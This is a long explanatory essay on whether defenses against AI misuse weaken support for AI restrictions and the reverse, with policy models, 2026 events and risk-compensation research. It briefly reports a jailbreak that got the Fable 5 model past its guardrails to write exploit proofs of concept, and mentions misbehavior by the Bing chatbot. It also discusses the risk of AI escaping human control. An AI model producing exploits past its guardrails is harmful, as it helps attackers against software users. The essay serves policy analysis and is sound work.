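# Do defenses against AI misuse weaken support for restricting AI, and do restrictions weaken defense?

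## Two claims about defense and restriction, and who makes them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, getting help with a pathogen, or faking a video of a candidate the week before an election. Governments and companies can reduce the damage in two broad ways. They can limit access to dangerous capabilities through licenses, caps on computing power, or models that only vetted customers may use. They can also make targets harder to hurt by patching software, stockpiling protective equipment, and building tools that detect fakes. Few people who write about the problem want only one of these approaches. But visible defenses could make people less willing to accept limits on the technology, and those limits could make people complacent about defense.

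Both defenses and restrictions were in use in the spring and summer of 2026. In April the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by late May, and the slow part of the work was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

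In June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 for vetted organizations only and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had extra guardrails that switched suspicious users to an older model (Masnick and Gellis 2026, on the blog Techdirt). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its guardrails, and used it to get Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that an attacker can exploit a given flaw. On June 12 the US government issued an export control directive suspending foreign access to both models (Turner, *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*), and Anthropic shut both down.

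Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same thing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16. The Commerce Department lifted the limits on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

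Stamos told Axios that defenders were in a race to fix the bugs and that the order had taken away a tool they needed to win it. He did not say that the patching had made limits unnecessary, or that the order would lull anyone into neglecting defense. Those would be arguments about complacency. A limit that takes a tool away from defenders weakens defense directly, even if nobody's beliefs about risk change. Arguments about AI policy often confuse this direct effect with complacency, so it helps to separate the two before looking at evidence.

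### Restrictions and defenses

A restriction is a rule or practice that limits who may build, obtain or use a dangerous AI capability. The June export order and Anthropic's own decision to limit Mythos Preview to its partners were both restrictions. A defense is a measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less harmful if it does, whoever has the capability. A patched server, for example, is harder to attack whether the attacker has the best AI model or none at all.

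Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make nearly the same distinction by setting out the steps that lead from an AI system to a harm. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. The paper calls measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying" and those that act on any later step adaptation, which it divides into avoidance, defence and remedy.

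Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to the victim to get into a company's systems. A general-purpose model can automate this. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognize the messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that what the criminal steals is worth less (remedy). All of these are defenses in the wider sense, since none depends on keeping the model away from the criminal.

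Some measures are hard to classify as defense or restriction. Guardrails that make a model refuse certain requests are restrictions, even if they feel like protection, because they work by limiting what users can get from the model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a defense. It limits what people can buy, but it leaves their access to AI untouched and would stop a would-be attacker who had never used a chatbot. A program like Glasswing is both, because it kept a capable model from the public and gave defenders a head start with it.

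Nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, means trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, list its main forms in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as export controls on hardware or software, licenses to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. Defenses are the specific measures a society takes to build or use that capacity.

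### The claims in steps

The first claim is that visible defenses weaken support for restrictions. Stated that baldly it is hard to test, because it packs several events into one. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. People notice the defense.
2. They come to think misuse is less likely or less harmful than they thought before.
3. For that reason they support restrictions less.
4. Policy follows. A legislature drops a bill, an agency lifts a control, or a developer opens a model to more users.
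5. The loosening is greater than the true fall in risk justifies.

Any step in this chain can fail. Much defensive work is dull and out of sight, so most of the public may not notice it. Those who do notice could even feel less safe, for example when they hear that a few dozen organizations have found ten thousand serious flaws. And people who feel safer may not change their minds about the rules if they supported them for another reason, such as distrust of the companies.

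The last step makes the claim a warning. If a defense halves the risk, relaxing the rules somewhat may be sensible, a response that can be called rational offsetting. The danger is that people will relax them more than the facts justify, which can easily happen when the visible part of a defense is larger than its effect. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings from its bug hunt, of which 217 were marked as fixed in its records. Such records may well miss some repairs, but anyone who used the number of flaws found to measure the gain in safety would have been badly wrong.

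The second claim is that restrictions lead societies to invest too little in defense. It breaks up in a similar way:

1. A government or developer adopts a restriction, and the people who would pay for defenses know about it.
2. They conclude that the capability will stay out of dangerous hands, or else the restriction simply uses up the attention, money and political effort that defense would have needed.
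3. They do less for defense than they would have done without the restriction.
4. What they do falls short of what the remaining risk calls for, counting the chance that the restriction fails.

The second step could happen in two different ways. Restrictions could reassure officials, the mirror image of the effect described in the first claim, or they could compete with defense for limited effort, even if officials feel no safer. The third step is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions. Low spending on defense alongside strict rules proves little, because the spending might have been low anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on pandemic prevention, a shortfall that restrictions on AI can't have caused.

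Neither claim says who is supposed to be doing the relaxing. There are at least four candidates, and they are in very different positions.

Users are the people and organizations that a defense protects. They bear the risk themselves and set their own precautions, as a hospital does when it decides how quickly to install updates. Each voter bears little of the risk and has little influence, and being wrong about licensing has almost no consequences for them. Officials hear from agencies, companies and experts, and can act without waiting for the public. The US government, for example, imposed its June limits and lifted them within 18 days.

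Developers set their own access rules and can change them even faster. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave vetted security teams wider access to models with reduced safeguards, after Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. This is consistent with the first claim, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic wanting more defenders to have these models because so many flaws were still open.

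A study which finds that drivers speed up when they wear seat belts is evidence about how people behave when they use a protection. It is weak evidence about whether voters who hear of better disease surveillance will turn against licensing, and weaker evidence about what a commerce secretary will do. A survey of voters, in turn, may not help predict whether a company will publish a model's weights.

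### How much weight to put on restriction

The writers who have shaped this debate mostly agree that restrictions on a given AI capability become less effective over time. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 at an estimated computing cost of at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to a growing number of increasingly small actors, eventually perhaps including private citizens.

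Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, bases her whole position on this point. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues against the view that strict and lasting nonproliferation is the only way to stop terrorists from using AI for catastrophic attacks. She credits the clearest statement of that view to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models open to misuse, and build safeguards into the models themselves. Toner replies that policy can target either the frontier, meaning the best models of the day, or a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The capabilities that would help a terrorist are of the second kind. Frontier models stay so expensive that only a few actors can afford to build them, but any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach,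 and what once took a world-class computing cluster often takes only a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium, at lower enrichment, every year. Inspectors could keep up at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A regime like that becomes both more invasive and less effective.

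Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her name for the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Her examples, which she presents as sketches and not expert advice, include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and funding vaccines that work against many pathogens. She supports limited, targeted nonproliferation because it lengthens the buffer, though on this view it helps only if somebody uses the extra time. She also supports better forecasting because it lets preparation start sooner.

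She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't offer the proposal as an answer to the risk that AI systems themselves escape human control, where she is much less confident that societies can adapt as they go.

Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as a complement to restriction. They compare it with climate policy, which cuts emissions and also adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. They argue that efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI focus too heavily on modifying capabilities, although developers can leave safeguards out, users can remove them or get around them with prompts, and thieves can steal the weights. Restrictions can also hinder legitimate uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist,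 but it would also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Bernardi's essay for general readers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the example of cars. Road deaths rose with traffic for decades, but seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving brought them down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more opposed to restriction, and they come close to stating the second claim outright. They write in *AI as Normal Technology* that relying on nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses" at the places where attacks would occur. They also call this reliance brittle because it depends on a single barrier, which could give way if a model's weights leaked, if alignment techniques failed, or if an adversary learned to train a comparable model. With limited exceptions,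 they think nonproliferation measures lower resilience and make the risks worse in the long run.

They returned to the subject in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that answers the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) grants that the evidence so far largely fits their picture of AI as a technology like electricity or the car. In that picture, attackers and defenders compete, as they did with viruses and antivirus software, and reach a new equilibrium without destroying the world. Thompson then asks what follows if the picture is wrong. He writes that an AI that improves itself would have no precedent, and cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, of a 60 percent chance of such an AI by 2028.

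According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because it produces dangers, in fields such as hacking and biology, that even its developers do not foresee. He writes that a government that believes this has to adopt extraordinary regulations and stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan add that he leaves the details of those regulations vague. If he is right about AI, nobody can count on defense catching up as it has in the past, and restriction becomes much more than a way to buy time.

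They reply that an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these criteria it meets, the stronger the justification it needs. They are open to some limits. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. But they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, which is a short buffer by Toner's standards, so they want to focus on defending schools, hospitals and power grids. They warn that "when the dam eventually breaks", a society that relied on nonproliferation and neglected resilience would suffer more.

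Kapoor and Narayanan's image resembles the levee effect, in which people build behind a flood wall and stop preparing for floods. The flood wall is a defense, but the dam in their image represents restriction, and the preparation missing downstream represents defense.

The 2026 essay also complicates the second claim. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly blame weak government for how little governments have done for resilience. Resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government does badly. A restriction takes only one decision by the executive branch, and it has the moral appeal of putting the burden on the companies that created the risk. If they are right, weak government may cause both the neglect of defense and the enthusiasm for restriction, without either causing the other.

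In November 2026, as they announced a new research organization, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They take rapid progress in AI more or less for granted and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor a broad portfolio of defenses and describe resilience as its most neglected part. They concede that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe and people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. In July, RAND had published a related argument by Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy.

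### Who states the first claim

The second claim has named advocates. None of these writers explicitly makes the first claim, that progress on defense will weaken support for restricting AI. If anyone else in AI policy advocates it, that person is not prominent.

Toner shows some awareness of the danger. She ends by saying that if her post leaves readers thinking "we can all relax", she has written it wrong. But she is worrying there about how people might take her own argument, and she does not develop the worry into a prediction about politics.

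Bernardi and colleagues welcome the loosening of restrictions that adaptation would allow. They write that without adaptation, the main ways to avoid unacceptable harm from openly released models involve restricting openness, and that adaptation could give society more of the benefits of openness with less of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and count some loosening as part of resilience, rather than a side effect of better defense. Their list of measures that promote resilience includes open model releases and wide availability of AI for defenders, though they advise pursuing these cautiously because such measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

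The test for extraordinary measures comes closest to providing a mechanism for the first claim. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a restriction is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative could deal with the same risk, and they give resilience as an example. They mean this as a reason to invest in resilience, but someone who believes the first claim would see it as a warning. This reasoning also skips the second of the steps set out above. A legislator could accept the argument and vote against a licensing bill while still thinking AI misuse is as dangerous as before. A study that measured only how worried people felt would miss this effect on support for restriction.

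## When looser rules are a sound response to better defenses, and when they go too far

A legislator who votes against a licensing bill because companies now patch their software faster may be making a good decision. That depends on how much harm the patching prevents, and on how much research the licenses would delay and how many products they would lead companies to abandon. The vote is rational offsetting if the legislator gives up no more restriction than the actual fall in risk justifies, and excessive compensation if the legislator gives up more.

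It can be reasonable to relax one precaution when another improves, and people do this in everyday life. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, give the example of someone who exercises a sensible amount, starts taking statins, and then exercises very slightly less. Reynolds, in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, argues that if governments used technology to cool the climate directly, cutting emissions somewhat less could leave people and the environment better off. So evidence that people relaxed one precaution when another improved doesn't by itself show that they made a mistake. A researcher would also have to work out how far they should have relaxed it.

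### A worked example

Suppose AI misuse would do 100 units of harm a year in a society with no defenses and no restrictions. Defenses stop a share d of this harm. Restrictions have a strictness r, from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a complete ban), and stop a share r of the remaining harm. Expected harm is then 100(1 − d)(1 − r).

Restrictions also impose a burden, say 100r². It is small for mild limits, which inconvenience few legitimate users, and each further tightening adds more than the last. A sensible government wants the lowest total of harm and burden. Tightening the rules prevents harm at a rate of 100(1 − d) and adds burden at a rate of 200r. The total is lowest when these rates are equal, at r = (1 − d)/2. This best level of strictness falls as defenses improve, because more of the attacks that the rules prevent would have failed anyway.

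| Situation | True d | Believed d | r | Harm | Cost of rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Defenses judged correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Rules left unchanged | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Defenses overrated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Weak defenses badly overrated | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 81 | 1 | 82 |

When new defenses stop 40 percent of the harm, the best response is to loosen the rules from 0.5 to 0.3. Harm then falls from 50 to 42, and the total of harm and the burden of restrictions falls from 75 to 51. A government that kept the rules at 0.5 would reduce harm to 30, but the burden of its restrictions would stay at 25, for a total of 55.

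If officials think the same defenses stop 80 percent, they loosen the rules to 0.1, and harm rises to 54, which is more than before anyone built the defenses. But the total is only 55, so society is much better off than it was at 75, though not as well off as it could be. In the last row, the defenses stop only 10 percent, but officials believe they stop 80. The total is then 82, and society would have been better off with no defenses.

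Whether harm has risen and whether the policy is mistaken are therefore separate questions that can have different answers. If officials believe that defenses stop 80 percent of the harm, harm ends up higher than before when the true share is below about 44 percent, but society ends up worse off than with no defenses only when the true share is below about 18 percent. A policy can also be mistaken even though harm has fallen. If the true share is 40 percent but officials believe it is 50, they set r at 0.25. Harm is then 45, lower than before, but the total is very slightly above the lowest achievable.

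In this example, the loss from misjudging defenses is 25 times the square of the gap between the share they are believed to stop and the share they actually stop. Small errors therefore matter little, while large ones do serious harm. Underestimating defenses causes the same loss as overestimating them by the same amount. If defenses stop 40 percent, the loss is 4 units whether we assume they stop nothing or 80 percent.

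Studies of risk compensation in drivers, such as the one by Sam Peltzman that gave the Peltzman effect its name, mostly count accidents and deaths. Those counts can show whether harm rose, but not whether people relaxed too much, because driving faster also has benefits that the counts leave out.

### When better defense justifies stricter rules

In the formula above, defense and restriction are substitutes, because more of one makes the other less valuable. Many writers on AI policy call them complements, usually meaning only that a sensible society would use both. *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, a study of climate policy, points out that economists use a stricter definition, under which two measures are complements if a fall in the cost of one makes it best to do more of both. Defense and restriction don't meet that definition in the worked example, even though the best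 policy there always combines some restriction with whatever defenses exist.

A different assumption about harm can reverse the result. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year on a power grid. Restrictions stop 100r of them, again at a cost of 100r², and repair crews can handle up to m of the rest. If more than m get past the restrictions, the grid collapses, at a cost of 90.

With no crews (m = 0), restrictions have to stop every attempt to prevent the collapse. That causes a loss of 100, which is more than the loss from the collapse itself, and stopping only most of the attempts achieves nothing, so the best strictness is zero. If the crews can handle 40 attempts, a strictness of 0.6 prevents the collapse at a loss of 36, far less than the collapse would cause. If they can handle 90, a strictness of 0.1 is enough. Restriction first becomes worthwhile when the crews can handle six attempts.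 The best strictness then jumps from 0 to 0.94, and it declines as the crews improve further.

So as defenses improve, a badly defended country might be right to tighten its rules and a well-defended one to relax them. Similarly, a longer "adaptation buffer", in Toner's term, helps more when defenders are ready to use it.

Climate models offer limited support for treating defenses and restrictions as complements. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, calculated the cheapest way to hold greenhouse gases at a set concentration while also adapting to warming. That plan cut emissions early and spent heavily on adaptation a few decades later, and they conclude that being able to adapt is no reason to postpone the cuts. But because they fixed the target in advance, their result only covers how to spread the effort over time. It leaves open whether better adaptation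 would justify a looser target, which is the closer parallel to loosening limits on AI.

### How a correct response can make catastrophe more likely

In the first worked example, officials who judge the defenses correctly never increase harm. At the best strictness, harm is 50(1 − d²), which falls as d grows. A model in Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* gives the opposite result.

Trammell, an economist, models an AI lab deciding how capable a system to deploy. The same mathematics fits a government deciding how much capability to allow. If C is the allowed capability and S is the amount of protection, society survives with probability e^(−C/S), which falls with more capability and rises with more protection. The decision-maker gets a payoff of C + k if society survives, where k is the value of life without AI, and zero if there is a catastrophe.

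The decision-maker wants to maximize the expected payoff, e^(−C/S)(C + k). Allowing slightly more capability raises this payoff at a rate of e^(−C/S), because surviving is worth more, and lowers it at a rate of e^(−C/S)(C + k)/S, because survival is less likely. These rates are equal when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k, which gives a survival probability of e^(−1+k/S). If S is no greater than k, the best choice is to allow no capability, and survival is certain.

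If k = 1, the decision-maker allows nothing at S = 1, and the probability of survival is 1. At S = 2, C is 1 and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. At S = 4, C is 3 and it falls to 0.47. Each doubling of protection makes catastrophe more likely, but the decision-maker has made no error. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, because by the decision-maker's values the extra capability is worth the extra risk. Anyone who cares mainly about survival will reject those values, but their objection is to the decision-maker's goals, not to its judgment of the risk.

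This happens because protection reduces the risk that comes with a given level of capability. When S doubles, the decision-maker can double C and face the same risk as before. Trammell compares this to a subsidy for growing carrots, after which a shopper may buy more potatoes or fewer, depending on tastes. Here k represents the relevant taste. If life without AI is worth no more than a catastrophe (k = 0), survival stays at 0.37 regardless of protection. If k is negative, protection raises survival. If k is positive, which is surely the usual case, protection lowers it.

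The model also assumes that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that C can't go above 3. The results are the same up to S = 4, but beyond that the rules can't be loosened any further, so all additional protection goes into safety. With S = 12, survival is back up to 0.78. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, since passengers gain little from reckless flying.

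Technology or the market might set the limit, but a law could too, and Trammell suggests combining more protection with a cap on capability. Another suggestion is to favor protection that makes systems already headed for release much safer without making it tempting to release far more capable ones.

Misjudgment makes things worse in this model too. Suppose S is 2 but the decision-maker believes it is 4, and so allows a capability of 3 instead of 1. Survival drops to 0.22, and the expected payoff is 0.89, less than the decision-maker would have got by allowing no AI.

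Trammell does not claim that this describes AI today, and expects that compensation is usually only partial. People also take time to respond to better protection, and risk is lower in the meantime. A commenter on the post added that the backfiring result requires "meaningful restraint", because people can only relax if safety concerns are already making them hold back a lot. The commenter saw no such restraint in AI, and Trammell largely agreed but thought this could change. It has changed somewhat, in that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public when it could have sold it.

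### The dangerous valley

Trammell's decision-maker bears the full consequences of the choice, but AI developers usually don't. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", a range of safety levels at which releasing a system is good for the developer but bad for society.

Here is an example of the valley with invented numbers. Releasing a system would gain its developer 10 and everyone else 10. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 20 and everyone else 180. The developer therefore gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 50 percent, but society, including the developer, gains only if it is below 10 percent. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance from 60 to 30 percent. The developer, which would have withheld the system before, now releases it, and society can expect a net loss of 40. A further cut of 30 percentage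 points would have eliminated the risk and taken everyone out of the valley.

The safeguards Guest and colleagues discuss are alignment work, which gets a system to act as its developer intends, including by refusing users who want help with a weapon. Under the definitions used so far, that is closer to a restriction than a defense, but the argument applies to anything that lowers the risk of a release, including better patching or disease surveillance. Guest and colleagues also extend it from developers to regulators and members of the public who influence whether a release goes ahead.

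One of their remedies is licensing, which would let an agency block a release that suits only the developer. Partial success with safeguards then becomes a reason to require a license, the reverse of the usual argument about substitutes. This remedy relies on the agency caring about the wider harm. Guest and colleagues say only that a government's incentives might be closer to society's than a company's are.

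Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same externality with three competing labs. Each lab gains from being first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, the labs race through the most dangerous phase of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power they use for capabilities research, the phase would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent.

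Extra protection without a limit on speed achieves much less. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the share in the main scenario, only lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 54 percent. These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate real risks. Gan took several of them from a forecasting group's worked example, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also finds that the contest to be first accounts for more of the danger than the externality.

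### When nobody knows how well the protection works

Developers and officials can end up in the valley even when they judge the risk accurately. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a different problem, in which decision-makers overestimate the protection they have. For example, a company may believe its safeguards against misuse are adequate until users find a jailbreak, or people may assume that a technique that works well on today's systems will keep future ones safe too. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have done the world good in 2023 by not using existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot behave better, because the chatbot's visible misbehavior raised awareness without doing much harm.

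A false sense of security can also make people careless about risks that the protection doesn't cover. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi studied child-resistant caps on medicines and other household products. Poisoning rates for products with the caps did not shift downward, apparently in part because parents grew careless and left the caps off, and poisonings from related products without caps increased. Viscusi calls this a lulling effect, though he acknowledges other changes in behavior during the 1970s may have contributed.

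Something similar could happen with limits on a general-purpose AI model, which may reduce the risk of both computer attacks and engineered pathogens. Better patching is a reason to relax such a limit only where it concerns computer attacks. An official who treats "AI misuse" as one risk with a single value of d will relax the limit too much.

Regulators usually have to write rules before they know how good the protection is. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares two ways of writing such rules, again for the danger that AI escapes human control. A government can cap the risk that a lab may create each month. The lab can then move faster as safety research succeeds, but must slow down if the research falls short. Or the government can fix the share of computing power that goes to each activity, which makes the timetable predictable but leaves the risk dependent on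 how well the research works.

In theory, the cap makes rational offsetting automatic, but it has two weaknesses. It requires measuring risk, which is much harder than counting chips. It can also cause long delays. The cap slows development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as in Gan's main scenario, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that fears foreign rivals may abandon the cap before then.

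Better evidence about productivity would make the choice easier. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out productivity below 69 percent of the assumed level can promise to respect the cap and to delay development by no more than a year. Keeping that promise means customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the loss falls to about 4 percent.

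### Insurance and moral hazard

Writers often call all of these effects moral hazard, an insurance term for taking less care when shielded from the cost of a loss. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, consider the term a misnomer for many kinds of risk compensation, in which no higher authority shields anyone. A hospital shows moral hazard if it neglects its security because the government will pay for any damage. If it spends less on security because it has good backups, it still bears its own losses and may be acting sensibly.

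Even real insurance doesn't always reduce care. The standard analysis, a 1972 paper by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller (a sprinkler system, for example), from self-protection, which makes it less likely (a better lock). *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarizes their finding that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection.

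The blog Healthcare Economist explains why. If the chance of a loss is p, a fair price for insurance is p/(1 − p), the amount a customer gives up if there is no loss for each extra dollar they have if there is one. A customer who cuts the chance of a loss from 20 to 10 percent lowers the fair price from 25 cents to 11. If the insurer can see the precaution and adjusts the price, buying insurance gives people another reason to be careful. If the insurer can't see it, the price stays the same, and customers take less care because they have less to lose from an accident.

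A government could use this mechanism when it pays for defenses, for instance by promising help after an attack only to hospitals that install updates promptly. It is harder to see how the mechanism would sustain support for restrictions, because voters get no discount for backing licensing.

If AI developers had to buy insurance, insurers could help regulate them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm by enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Insurers can refuse to cover a careless company, charge it more, or require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to reduce harm from frontier AI, where competition and overconfidence lead developers to take too little care, but that the market won't achieve this on its own.

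If many AI companies were required to carry modest insurance for all sorts of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers to require only a few leading developers to carry cover of $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes, and to bar them from using their own subsidiaries as insurers. This would probably produce a single specialized insurer, perhaps owned by the developers, with a strong financial reason to estimate the risk correctly. Insurers have a mixed record of estimating risk. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers of business interruption had not recognized their exposure and took heavy losses.

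Insurance of this kind might weaken support for government rules. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls it "a very warranted concern" that effective private regulation will crowd out public regulation and keep the state from building expertise. But the two sometimes reinforce each other. The threat of government intervention can keep private regulators honest, and insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied to make it compulsory, as they did with the airbag.

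The airbag is a good counterexample to the claim that private regulation always displaces public regulation. The point about threats is weaker, because a government that has let its own expertise decline can't make very convincing threats. Trout acknowledges that a full treatment would need its own paper, so whether insurance would crowd out regulation of frontier AI remains open.

### What the models leave out

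All of the worked examples add up gains and losses without showing who gets them. In the example where defenses stop 40 percent of the harm, that figure could be an average of 80 percent for well-funded hospitals and zero for small clinics, with each group facing half the danger. Loosening the rules from 0.5 to 0.3 would still be the best policy by the total. Harm to the hospitals would fall from 25 to 7, but harm to the clinics would rise from 25 to 35, because they would gain no protection from the defenses and lose some from the rules. A policy that counts as rational offsetting for society can therefore leave the least protected people worse off, and the formula includes no compensation for them.

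The models also leave out lobbying. Their decision-makers may be wrong about the defenses, but nobody tries to mislead them. In practice, companies that would profit from looser rules have a reason to exaggerate how well defenses work. Guest and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers do safety work mainly for show.

Companies can also press for looser rules without mentioning defenses. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that governments easily renegotiate thresholds based on computing power as economic priorities shift, because nobody has settled what counts as turning AI into a weapon. Lobbyists may accept a weak rule instead of none, but that is not necessarily better. In some models, including the one in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules lower developers' safety effort.

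Defense has its own political supporters. The UN climate panel's review, IPCC's *Mitigation and adaptation*, describes interest groups competing for limited funds. It cites a model in which countries with a strong climate protection industry prefer to cut emissions, while public pressure for adaptation depends on extreme weather. If AI policy works in a similar way, the mix of restriction and defense will depend partly on which industries are strong and what went wrong most recently.

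Finally, the models assume officials can reset the rules at any time. Suppose that new defenses are equally likely to stop 80 percent of the harm or none of it, and that everyone will know which after a year. If officials can change the rules freely, they should plan for the average of 40 percent and loosen the strictness from 0.5 to 0.3 at once. If they can loosen the rules later but never tighten them, staying at 0.5 for the first year makes that year 4 units worse than loosening to 0.3 would. But it makes each later year 2 units better on average, because officials aren't stuck with lax rules if the defenses turn out to be useless. Over three years, the best choice for the first year is to loosen partway, to 0.4.

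Once firms have built businesses on looser rules, it is hard for officials to tighten them again, even if they promised to do so should the defenses work less well than expected. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe a similar problem with floodplains, where a government cannot credibly refuse flood protection to people who have already moved in. Keeping strict rules for longer is also risky, because unused computing power can build up while a limit is in place and, as Gan notes, allow a sudden rush of development when the limit ends.

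Some restrictions are easy to restore. The US government imposed its June export order overnight and could do so again. Guest and colleagues advise developers to offer risky models through their own servers so that they can change or withdraw access if they have overestimated the safeguards. Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them.

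## Whether protected people take more risks: cars, helmets, masks and HIV drugs

In theory, better protection could lead people to take no more risk, slightly more, or much more. For about fifty years, researchers have been trying to find out which happens, mostly by studying drivers.

### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices, assuming that people drove the safer cars exactly as they had driven the old ones.

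Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought drivers would trade some of the added safety for what he called "driving intensity", meaning more speed and thrills. To test this, he used past trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate the death rate without the rules, and compared it with the actual rate. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit from the regulation.

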